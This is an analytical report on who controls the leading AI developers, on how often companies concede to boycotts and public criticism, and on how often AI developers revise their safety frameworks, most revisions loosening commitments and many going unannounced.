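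Founders also spend more. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, examined 2,327 large American companies from 1992 to 2002, of which founders ran 361 for at least part of the period. The founder-led companies spent up to 22% more on research and development and up to 38% more on buildings, equipment and other capital. Fahlenbrach considered whether this was a sign of overconfidence, but shareholders didn't react badly when founders announced acquisitions, and the companies' shares did unusually well. At an AI developer, a confident founder might defend heavy spending on models at the expense of a safety commitment.

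A founder's influence can also outlast the founder, because employees who joined for the original plan may resist a new one. *Labor Pains*, a study of high-technology startups, found that more employees left when leaders changed the company's basic approach to employment, and that this turnover hurt later performance. The departures were concentrated among the most senior staff, which suggests that longtime employees were disenchanted. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, again used founders' premature deaths and found that losing a founder made employees more likely to leave. The effect was stronger in older and larger startups, so employees' ties to the founder did not seem to weaken as the company grew.

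Neither study estimates how many years a founding culture survives, but both suggest that changing course is disruptive when staff care about the old one. At an AI developer, employees who joined because of a safety promise would be angry if the company weakened it, while those who joined to build the most capable models would be angry if it slowed down to please critics.

### Who controls the AI developers

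Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to list its shares on the Nasdaq. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that an entity called Founder LLC will own a single "Class F" share, giving chief executive Dario Amodei and six others 50.1% of the votes. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company still considers Mann a co-founder, although he is not in the group.

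The founders' majority applies to general shareholder matters, but a separate trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Anthropic set up this Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep the company to its public mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which will run the company only once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than AI safety in particular. A board elected by the trust could in principle dismiss Amodei, but it would probably need the employees' support.

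Since a restructuring in October 2025, **OpenAI**'s nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the directors of the company that runs the business, and it can remove them. The restructuring gave Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, no special block of votes.

**Google DeepMind** belongs to Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held about 38% of the votes when Google went public in 2004 and 57% a year later, according to *Ousted* (Aran and Pollman, 2023). They still have slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes, but they gave up their executive posts in 2019. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and runs it, has no comparable power over Alphabet.

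Meta and xAI each have one dominant founder. Mark Zuckerberg has kept voting control of Meta since it went public in 2012, and Aran and colleagues quote a 2022 estimate that he held more than 57% of the votes. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq in June. Adams and Ferreira report that Elon Musk owns about 42% of the economic rights in SpaceX and controls more than 80% of the votes.

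| Developer | Who has the votes | Who chooses the directors | Does a founder run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders, 50.1% on general matters (planned for the flotation) | The trust elects most of them; founders and employees together can overrule it | Yes, Amodei |
| OpenAI | Foundation, Microsoft, staff and other investors share ownership | The nonprofit foundation | Yes, Altman |
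| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, just over half of Alphabet's | Alphabet's shareholders, so in effect Page and Brin | Hassabis runs DeepMind; no founder runs Alphabet |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, a majority | Shareholders, so in effect Zuckerberg | Yes, Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Musk, more than 80% of SpaceX's | Shareholders, so in effect Musk | Yes, Musk |

"Founder-controlled" covers several different situations. Zuckerberg and Musk have voting control and are also chief executives. Page and Brin have voting control of Alphabet but no longer run it, while Altman is OpenAI's chief executive but doesn't have voting control. The difference matters because the experiments on commitment to failing projects concern the person who made the original choice. Page and Brin could order a change to Google DeepMind's safety framework, and they would have few decisions of their own to defend because other people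 wrote it.

Control by one person may also make a company harder to predict without making it less likely, on average, to change course. Suppose that among ten founder-controlled companies, five founders concede to critics 10% of the time and five concede 50% of the time, for an average of 30%. Ten ordinary companies could have the same average with each close to 30%. A forecaster would start from 30% for a company in either group, but knowing a founder's record of changing course would improve the forecast far more in the first group.

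### When votes are not enough

Founders sometimes lose their jobs despite having the votes to keep them. Aran and Pollman collected cases of this kind:

- Adam Neumann had a majority of the votes at the office-rental company WeWork. In 2019 its planned flotation collapsed and it began to run out of cash. Neumann, who had borrowed heavily from banks against his shares, gave up the top job and accepted a rescue from the investor SoftBank that included a loan to repay them.
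- John Foley held nearly 40% of the votes at the exercise-bike maker Peloton, and two co-founders held another 18%. He resigned as chief executive in 2022 after the share price collapsed and an activist fund campaigned for his removal. Goldman Sachs had also been asking him for more collateral on personal loans.
- Travis Kalanick, who controlled most of the votes at Uber, resigned in 2017 after a series of scandals, under pressure from investors with only 40%.

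Aran and Pollman chose these companies because the founders left, and they say it is hard to quantify how often such departures happen. Still, the cases show that the pressure came from WeWork's need for cash, Foley's debts, and Uber's trouble with regulators. A profitable company whose founder has no such debts would be much harder to pressure. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand at the time of its filing, by Mowshowitz's account, but also about $800 billion in commitments for computing power. Its investors can't outvote the founders, but the founders may need more money from them.

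OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 is almost the reverse of these cases, because Altman kept his job even though he owned no shares and had no shareholder votes. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, another co-founder, as chair, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

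Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and the directors appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that kept only one of the four directors who had dismissed him.

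The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that they had acted within their discretion, although it found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. But the directors couldn't make the staff stay, and Microsoft had offered the staff jobs. Employees probably wanted Altman back for financial reasons as well as out of loyalty. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and a mass departure would probably have stopped the sale.

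WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, although many people assumed at the time that the directors had acted over safety. It would therefore be wrong to treat the crisis as a failed attempt to change OpenAI's safety strategy. OpenAI announced the team behind its Preparedness Framework in October, before the crisis began, and published the first version on 18 December, less than a month after Altman's return. The company seems to have continued with its strategy while its leadership changed twice.

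That first framework let the board reverse management's safety decisions. The events of November give some reason to doubt how far a board could use that power against the wishes of the staff and the company's main partner. Critics who persuade OpenAI's directors but not its staff may win a decision that doesn't last.

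## How often do companies give way to public pressure?

The best evidence on how often companies give way to public pressure comes from consumer boycotts, in which campaigners ask people to stop buying from a company until it changes something. Boycotts are fairly easy to count because each one, much like a criticism episode, has a date, a named target and usually a specific demand. About a quarter of the boycotts in the best-known American sample won a concession. That figure is probably too high for public criticism in general, because researchers found the boycotts by searching the news, which would miss those that got no coverage.

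### Where the 25% comes from

About 25% of the company boycotts studied by Brayden King of Northwestern University led to a concession, according to Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). King's research assistants searched five national newspapers from 1990 to 2005 for the word "boycott", read each article, and kept boycotts of companies with publicly traded shares. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) describes 133 boycotts with 189 targets, and 177 of the targets had complete enough data to analyse.

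The boycotters had very different politics. Religious grievances were the most common reason for a boycott (23%), followed by racial discrimination (13%), the environment (11%) and labour issues (10%). Their demands also varied widely in cost. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced plans to spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses. Withdrawing an advertisement costs a carmaker very little compared with, say, raising wages throughout its supply chain. King writes of boycotts winning "some sort of concession", so the 25% includes partial concessions.

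A later sample gives a similar rate. In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, McDonnell, King and Soule (2015) randomly selected 300 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 and searched newswires and press releases for boycotts of them between 1993 and 2009. Of the 210 boycotts they found, 22.4% ended in a concession.

One figure doesn't fit. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* quotes a Kellogg School summary of an earlier paper by King, from 2008, in which 53 of 144 companies conceded. Applying the Wilson formula to all three counts gives these ranges:

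| Sample | Concessions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's boycotts, 1990–2005 | about 33 of 133 | 25% | 18% to 33% |
| McDonnell and colleagues' boycotts, 1993–2009 | 47 of 210 | 22% | 17% to 28% |
| Companies in King's 2008 paper, as NewsOne quotes it | 53 of 144 | 37% | 29% to 45% |

McDonnell, King and Soule report the same 2008 paper's rate as 25%, so the 37% may come from a different way of counting. The 37% is a share of companies, and one successful boycott can bring concessions from several companies at once. The lower figure seems the better starting point, because King co-wrote the paper that reports it and the separate sample has a similar rate. The samples overlap in time and probably share some boycotts, so we can't pool them to get a narrower interval.

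The same record looks much less encouraging for campaigners when successes are divided by the total number of company-years. McDonnell and colleagues followed 300 companies for 17 years (5,100 company-years) and found 47 successful boycotts, fewer than one per hundred company-years. Most large companies faced no boycott in most years.

### Why the rate for ordinary criticism is probably lower

King's sample includes only boycotts reported by at least one of the five newspapers, and King acknowledges that this leaves out boycotts that got no coverage. The unreported boycotts probably did worse, and McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, think it likely that none of the targeted companies responded in any way.

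If they are right, the true rate depends on how many boycotts the newspapers missed. With $u$ unreported boycotts for every reported one, and no concessions among the unreported, the overall rate is

$$\frac{0.25}{1+u}$$

The success rate is 12.5% if the newspapers missed one boycott for every one they covered, and about 6% if they missed three. Nobody knows how many they missed. Editors may also be more likely to mention an obscure boycott once it has succeeded, which would further inflate the success rate among covered boycotts.

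Most criticism takes less organising than even an unreported boycott. A researcher who publishes a critical essay makes a public demand without asking anyone to stop buying anything. If such demands succeed less often than boycotts, the success rate for criticism in general is lower still.

Newspaper searches also miss some cases where companies gave in easily, because a company that gives in early may never face a boycott. In 2003, for example, the razor maker Gillette agreed to a shareholder proposal about environmental risk before it came to a vote, and the shareholders withdrew it. A forecaster estimating how often companies give in to any pressure, public or private, should adjust the boycott rate down by less.

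The rate may also have fallen since 2005, though the sources that suggest this don't measure it. UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017), an essay by a boycott researcher, notes that one campaign against Donald Trump's business connections had called for boycotts of more than 50 companies in about 200 days. The researcher argues that each new boycott makes the others less likely to succeed. In Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), King said that companies might do better to wait for the public's attention to move on. Some boycotts now also provoke a "buycott", in which the company's supporters make a point of shopping there, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?*

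### Why some companies concede and others don't

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) tried to explain the difference. In this model, activists have little direct power over a company. A boycott threatens the company's sales or reputation, but activists depend on third parties, such as the media, to carry that threat to the people whose opinion the company cares about. Companies that have recently lost sales or reputation should be more vulnerable to the same coverage.

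King found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and that this effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently declined. A previous fall in sales mattered less than the model predicted. According to the Kellogg summary that NewsOne quotes, it made no statistically significant difference, even for boycotts with media coverage.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate how a damaged reputation could strengthen the effect of coverage. Suppose heavy coverage of a boycott raises the chance of a concession from 15% to 25% at a company with a steady reputation, but from 15% to 45% at a company whose reputation has just fallen. A forecaster who knew only how much coverage the boycott had received, or only that the company's reputation had fallen, would miss most of that difference.

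Boycotts seem to work mainly by hurting a company's reputation, since they rarely reduce sales much. Consumers stick to their habits, and many people who join a boycott weren't customers to begin with. King gives the example of the animal-rights group PETA, whose members were never likely to eat much at KFC.

King found that companies' share prices fell by an average of half a percent when activists announced a boycott, and by about 0.7% for each later day of national coverage. He measured these falls against what each share price's past behaviour and the wider market would predict, and left out cases where other important news, such as an earnings announcement, came at the same time. Investors may have been reacting to the prospect of regulation or of losing staff and suppliers, as well as to the boycott.

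Boycotts of companies near the top of *Fortune*'s "Most Admired" list received 4.4 times as much of this coverage as boycotts of companies that weren't on it. King concluded that highly regarded companies do better to concede early, but the 2008 results suggest that they often refuse. A good reputation may make executives feel safe at first, even though it will bring them more bad publicity if the boycott continues.

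It's less certain that coverage itself causes concessions. Journalists write more about companies that have done something seriously wrong, and those companies have other reasons to change. A campaign that gets the same number of articles for a weak complaint might therefore achieve much less.

A campaign that newspapers mostly ignore may still win a concession if a government takes its side. *Social Protest and Corporate Change* (Dixon and colleagues, 2016) compares campaigns against companies in the 1990s and early 2000s to find which combinations of conditions led to each outcome, rather than estimating the effect of each condition separately. Widespread protest helped activists when the company was highly visible, and when the protest came with either supportive government action or heavy media scrutiny. Several combinations ended in success for the activists, and several others ended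 well for the company. The method doesn't estimate how likely each combination is to succeed, so it offers no way to adjust the 25%.

### Good deeds instead of concessions

Companies can also answer bad publicity with good publicity. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes it considered violent and anti-Christian. Two months later Burger King ran newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television".

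McDonnell and King measured how common such symbolic responses are. They collected 195 boycotts from 1990 to 2005, yielding 221 usable pairs of a boycott and a target company. For each target, they counted press releases about good works, such as disaster relief, environmental programmes and support for schools, in the six months before the boycott and the six months after. They then matched each target with a company that had not faced the boycott but had a similar size, reputation and record of such announcements.

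| Average number of good-works press releases | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Boycotted companies | 2.42 | 3.37 |
| Comparison companies | 2.61 | about 2.4 |

Boycotted companies issued 0.94 more of these releases on average after the boycott, while the comparison companies issued slightly fewer. McDonnell and King's estimates, which account for each company's other press releases, imply that a boycott raised the rate by nearly 60% relative to the comparison group. None of the releases mentioned the boycott, and the new ones were not longer than the old ones or more likely to announce a donation.

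Changes in individual companies' output varied widely around the average, from 12 fewer releases to 17 more. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott raised the rate of good-works releases by about 12%. Coverage also makes concessions more likely, so the same pressure can produce either response or both. Toyota, for example, withdrew its advertisement and also announced its new spending. A burst of charitable announcements is therefore not a reliable sign that a company has decided against conceding.

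Among companies that had issued no press releases about good works before the boycott, highly admired ones had about an 8% chance of issuing at least four afterwards, compared with less than 1% for companies outside the *Fortune* list. Among companies with ten earlier releases, the highly admired ones were less likely to issue at least four, with a chance of a little over 50% compared with nearly 70% for companies outside the list.

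McDonnell and King attribute this to executives' belief that a reputation for good works, built over years, protects them, so they worry less about a boycott. The public may give such a company the benefit of the doubt, but the study measured companies' behavior, not public opinion. An admired company that already publishes a lot about its good works may also see little to gain from publishing more. Either way, critics might find a company with an excellent reputation for responsibility surprisingly unresponsive.

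### How a symbolic step can help the next critic

McDonnell, King and Soule asked whether the defensive gestures companies make after activists target them change those companies later. They looked at two common gestures, publishing a social responsibility report and setting up a board committee on the subject. Between 1993 and 2009, the share of their 300 companies with such a committee rose from about 13% to 28%, and the share publishing a report rose from almost none to about 26%, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015).

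To measure openness to critics, they used shareholder proposals on social issues. A company can agree to a proposal, let shareholders vote on it, or ask the US financial regulator for permission to leave it off the ballot. If a company receives $V$ proposals in a year, agrees to $P$ of them and challenges $N$, its score is

$$R=\begin{cases}\dfrac{P^2-PN}{V^2} & \text{if } P>N\\[6pt] 0 & \text{if } P=N\\[2pt] \dfrac{PN-N^2}{V^2} & \text{if } N>P\end{cases}$$

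The score runs from −1 for a company that challenges every proposal to 1 for a company that agrees to all of them. A company that receives four proposals, agrees to three and challenges one scores 0.375.

McDonnell and colleagues matched 121 cases in which a company adopted a report or committee with 121 similar companies that didn't. From the year before adoption to the year after, the adopters' openness scores improved by 0.23 relative to the others. The gap was still 0.21 four years after adoption. However, the adopters' own scores rose by only about 0.09, and more than half of the 0.23 gap arose because the other companies became less open.

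The researchers suggest that a report gives critics information to use, and that directors on a committee become answerable for what the company does. King adds that somebody has to write the report, and that companies sometimes hire former activists to do it. Or these companies may have already decided to be more open, and set up the committee as part of that decision. The matching can't rule this out, because it uses only characteristics the researchers could observe.

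The companies' ratings for social responsibility did not rise with their openness. McDonnell and colleagues treat this as evidence that a general turn towards responsibility doesn't explain their result. It may also mean that the companies became easier to negotiate with but didn't behave much better.

The sportswear company Nike denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories for many years. After protests at more than 40 universities in the late 1990s, it adopted a code of conduct in 1999 and carried out more than 600 factory audits over the following five years. It created a board committee and published its first responsibility report in 2001. A researcher who counted only changes made within twelve months of each campaign would have recorded "no change" for most of the earlier campaigns, although those campaigns may have helped bring about the later concessions.

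Nike is unusual, though, because companies tend to respond to activists the same way each time. A company's record of conceding or refusing is therefore a useful guide to what it will do next.

### How long concessions last

Counts of boycott results usually don't cover whether companies keep their promises. Campaigns about hens are a rare exception, because animal-welfare groups have persuaded many companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens by a stated date, and have then tracked whether they did. Sarfas, in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, reports that companies had fulfilled 92% of the promises due by 2024, up from 89% a year earlier.

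Some companies kept their promises late. *89% of cage-free egg commitments*, which discusses the previous year's count, includes an update showing that the share of promises due by 2023 that had been kept rose from 89% to 93%. A check on the day of the deadline would therefore have understated how reliable companies were.

The 92% is a share of promises made, so it leaves out every company that refused to promise anything and can't be compared directly with the 25% for boycotts. If a quarter of campaigns won a promise and companies kept 92% of those promises, 23% of campaigns would end in a changed practice.

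Campaigners also produced the count themselves, and it is of companies, not hens. A commenter on *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* pointed out that it would overstate progress if the companies that use the most eggs were falling behind. Laws explain some of the result too. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that the European Union banned the older type of battery cage from 2012, and that ten US states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens. Many more promises came due in 2025, and BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026) reports that several large American food-service companies have not published their progress.

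Corporate diversity programmes in the United States have faced more organised opposition than egg promises did. The Human Rights Campaign, an LGBTQ advocacy group, has rated companies on their workplace policies since 2002 through a voluntary survey. In 2024 the retailer Lowe's, the brewer Molson Coors and Jack Daniel's maker Brown-Forman withdrew from the survey while cutting back their diversity programmes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Lowe's also planned to stop sponsoring some festivals and parades.

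Many more companies followed, and the number of Fortune 500 companies taking part in the Human Rights Campaign's Equality Index fell 65% in the 2026 edition, from 377 to 131 (Hotspots Magazine, *More than half of Fortune 500 abandon HRC LGBTQ survey*, 2026). Many of those that left hold federal contracts, so they had reason to worry when the government turned against diversity programmes. Total participation stayed at about 1,450 companies, and 108 Fortune 500 companies still earned a perfect score (Parisi, *Human Rights Campaign's Equality Index sees a 65% decline*, 2026).

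The policies seem to have lasted better than the companies' willingness to talk about them. The Human Rights Campaign found no decline in any of the policies it measures. It has an interest in saying so, and if its comparison relies mainly on companies that still answer the survey, it would miss cuts at the companies that left. Still, it would make sense for companies to give up publicity first, because leaving a survey takes one decision and removes an obvious target, while withdrawing health benefits would anger employees the company needs.

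A company that has replaced its cages has also spent money it can't recover, and in some places going back would be illegal. So a concession probably lasts longest when the company has built something to carry it out, when the law requires it, or when outsiders keep checking. A promise to disclose information has little of this protection against a powerful opponent. But two cases can't establish a general rule, and these differ in too many ways to tell which protection matters most.

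### How AI developers differ from these companies

All the companies in King's sample were publicly traded, so bad publicity could lower their share price within a day. A privately owned developer has no daily share price. Its investors may still react, but mainly when it next needs money, and the public can't see how worried they are. This difference is shrinking as more AI developers list their shares.

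Private companies also don't have to put outsiders' proposals on a public ballot. At a listed company, a founder with most of the votes can defeat any proposal, but this matters less because proposals rarely win anyway. McDonnell and colleagues cite figures showing that only four of 1,181 shareholder proposals at 250 large companies won a majority between 2006 and 2014. Activists used the proposals to get attention and start negotiations, which they can also do when a founder controls the vote.

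Customers of the leading AI developers have few alternatives. In *Do boycotts against McDonald's and Starbucks work?* (Mello-Klein, 2023), marketing professor Yakov Bart says that boycotts are often less likely to succeed against companies with a lot of market power. Customers who object to one developer's safety strategy can switch to a competitor, but avoiding a practice that all the leading developers share would mean giving up the most capable models. Even switching to a competitor would be expensive for businesses that have built products on a particular model.

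Many critics of AI developers are researchers, campaigners or legislators whose own spending hardly affects a developer's revenue. This probably lowers the chance of a concession less than one might expect, because boycotts seem to work mainly through reputation rather than lost sales, and PETA's members weren't KFC's customers either.

The difference between the demands may be bigger. Newspaper readers can immediately understand a complaint about an offensive advertisement or a caged hen, and easily see whether the company has dealt with it. A demand to lower a risk threshold in a safety framework takes much longer to explain, and journalists have less reason to cover it unless something has gone wrong.

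## How often do AI developers rewrite their safety frameworks, and in which direction?

By September 2026, seven of the twelve AI developers with a safety framework had revised it at least once. In the revisions that Zhu compared line by line, about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments loosened them, dropped them or moved them out of the framework. Unlike studies of boycotts, which look at what a company did after a demand, these figures include revisions made for any reason.

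### How often each developer revises

The changelog at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dates nine versions, so Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The text of Zhu's study mentions seven revisions, but its list of versions agrees with the changelog. OpenAI released its second version with *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind's dates come from Zhu's list. The rates below are calculated up to 1 September 2026, just before Zhu coded the texts.

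| Developer | First version | Revisions | Revisions per year | Whole-number revisions per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 15 October 2024; 31 March and 14 May 2025; 24 February, 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 4 February and 22 September 2025; 17 April 2026 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 15 April 2025 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

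Anthropic revised its safety framework three times in the first 29 months and then five times between late February and early July 2026. Most of those five revisions were small. Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications, and Zhu found five material changes in it, compared with 86 in version 3.0. Anthropic revises about seven times as often as OpenAI if every version counts equally, but less than twice as often if only whole-number versions such as 2.0 and 3.0 count. By the second measure, Google DeepMind revises more often than both.

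Google DeepMind has been the most regular of the three, with seven to nine months between versions. OpenAI's estimated rate is based on only one revision in 2.7 years. If revisions occur at random, that record is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about two a year.

Among the other developers, xAI revised its framework four times between February 2025 and June 2026, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver revised theirs once each. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had not published a second version. Together the twelve developers made 19 revisions in about 23 developer-years, or 0.8 per developer per year. Without Anthropic the rate is 0.5, which is probably the better starting estimate for a developer with a short record.

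These counts leave out promises that developers make in other documents. Anthropic's separate compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers can see its list of changes but can't check the list against the old texts. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the goals it has completed or meaningfully changed. In October 2026, Anthropic retired a goal about finding ways around its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons because it had met the goal before the January 2027 target. Retiring a finished goal doesn't loosen Anthropic's commitments, but Anthropic could also make an unfinished goal easier without issuing a new version of the policy.

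### What counts as stronger or weaker

Zhu's collection holds 43 framework texts from the twelve developers, including nine files that developers replaced without changing the version label. From these, Zhu traced commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, which produced 710 records. Each record follows one commitment from one version to the next. The coder looks for the passage in the later version that covers the same subject, wherever it now stands, and assigns one of six codes:

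- retained, if nothing material changed
- strengthened, if the commitment became stricter in at least one material respect, such as its scope or its trigger
- weakened, if it became looser in at least one such respect
- removed, if the later version has no counterpart
- relocated, if it survives only in a companion document or in a section of non-binding recommendations
- added, if the earlier version had no counterpart

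Zhu ranks the strength of an obligation by its wording. "Must", "will" and plain statements of current practice are strongest, followed by "aim to" and "intend to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". If a developer promises to test for dangers "including" four named ones and later names only three, the commitment has weakened, but dropping one makes no material difference if the four were introduced with "for example".

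Fifty-four commitments became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Zhu codes these as weakened, which biases the results toward weakening.

"Weakened" means that the text binds the developer less tightly, and a looser rule can sometimes be a better one. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive tests from three months to six, which is a weakening under Zhu's rules. Anthropic (2026) explains that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that the short interval led to rushed work. That explanation may well be right, but a developer that found the rule inconvenient would also give it.

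### Three quarters, or about half?

These are the changes Zhu found in each pair of versions:

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, first to second version | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
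| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 230 | 77 | 173 |

Zhu reports that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, which is 75% (95% interval 70% to 80%). Zhu's rows add up to 307, but the share is still 75%. Nine of the twelve revisions loosened more commitments than they tightened. The exceptions are Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's version 2 and xAI's small revision of December 2025. Most of Google DeepMind's changes in September 2025 loosened commitments, but most of its changes seven months later tightened them, so the direction of one revision may not predict the direction of the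 next.

The 75% figure excludes the 173 commitments that developers added. Including those, there were 480 material changes, of which 48% loosened an existing commitment, 16% strengthened one and 36% added a new one. The 48% figure describes the makeup of a typical revision. But someone who knows only that a developer has materially changed a particular existing commitment should be about 75% confident that it is now looser.

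The earlier versions in the twelve pairs contained 536 commitments. Developers loosened, removed or relocated 43% of them, strengthened 14% and left 43% materially unchanged. For a critic who wants to protect a clause, these percentages are more useful than the two earlier figures, which don't measure how often existing commitments survive. However, Zhu's main analysis covers mostly large revisions. It leaves out seven of the 19 revisions, six of them Anthropic's. As a check, Zhu later traced one of those six, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that Anthropic had weakened four commitments and kept 56 as they were.

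The changelog suggests that some of Anthropic's other small revisions loosened its framework and others tightened it. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats one of its security standards had to cover. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 did both. Anthropic now has to disclose when it redacts a public risk report, but it has to show the full text to only 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

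Not every addition strengthens a framework. A new commitment can be as weak as "may consider", and it can replace a firmer one. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, for instance, added regular risk reports and removed the company's promise to pause on its own, for reasons Anthropic explained at length. Each counts as one change, although only the promise to pause could have stopped development. Meta's single revision accounts for a third of all the additions, and without Meta the loosened share rises from 48% to 55%. Naver's earlier framework is public only as an English summary, so some of its additions may be old promises that the summary left out.

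The 75% figure holds up fairly well under similar checks. Anthropic's two rewrites account for 103 of the 230 loosened commitments, and the share falls to 67% without Anthropic. Without any other single developer, it stays between 73% and 78%. Even if we counted all 54 mixed changes as strengthenings, which is surely too generous, the share would be about 58%.

### Changes that developers don't report

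Most developers publish some account of each revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu compared these accounts with the frameworks' texts. A change counts as announced if a reader of the account alone would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not the direction of the change. It is silent if the account mentions neither the commitment nor its type.

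Of 392 material changes, 118 (30%) were silent, or 252 (64%) if partial announcements are counted as silent. Microsoft's change to its review schedule, for example, was partially announced. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the reviews would become less frequent.

Other changes were silent on both readings. In its first framework, OpenAI said it would continue to enable access for outside researchers and governments. The second version has only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the change in any of the changelog's twelve items. In version 1.0 of its framework, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outran its safety procedures. Version 2.0 loosened this commitment, the best-known in any framework, by allowing interim measures instead if they gave the same level of assurance.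 Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's account of the changes. Sixteen months after version 2.0, Anthropic announced that it was dropping the commitment.

These rates exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be 71% and the lenient rate 43%.

Developers were also less open about loosening their commitments than about tightening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Of the eight revisions that came with an account, all but Anthropic's first showed the same pattern. If direction made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive rather than strong. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silent.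 Developers seem to mention the areas they loosened about as often as the areas they tightened, but they are less likely to state the direction when they loosened them. Zhu doesn't infer that developers meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about what they have added.

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to about 14,000 words but, on the strict reading, leaves out 58 of the 86 material changes. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for five of its other revisions. These show every edit, but readers still have to work out which ones matter.

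In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. xAI and Google DeepMind issued new versions during the study, and scores on several criteria fell.

In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give qualified outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately into a statement that it "may" do so.

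Google DeepMind made similar changes in version 3.0:

- It had promised to update its safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe enough, as testing and threat models developed. Now it "may" update them if it sees a need.
- It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".
- One threshold had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example. The new version refers to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number.
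- It could now take into account how much risk its model added relative to competitors' models when deciding on deployment.

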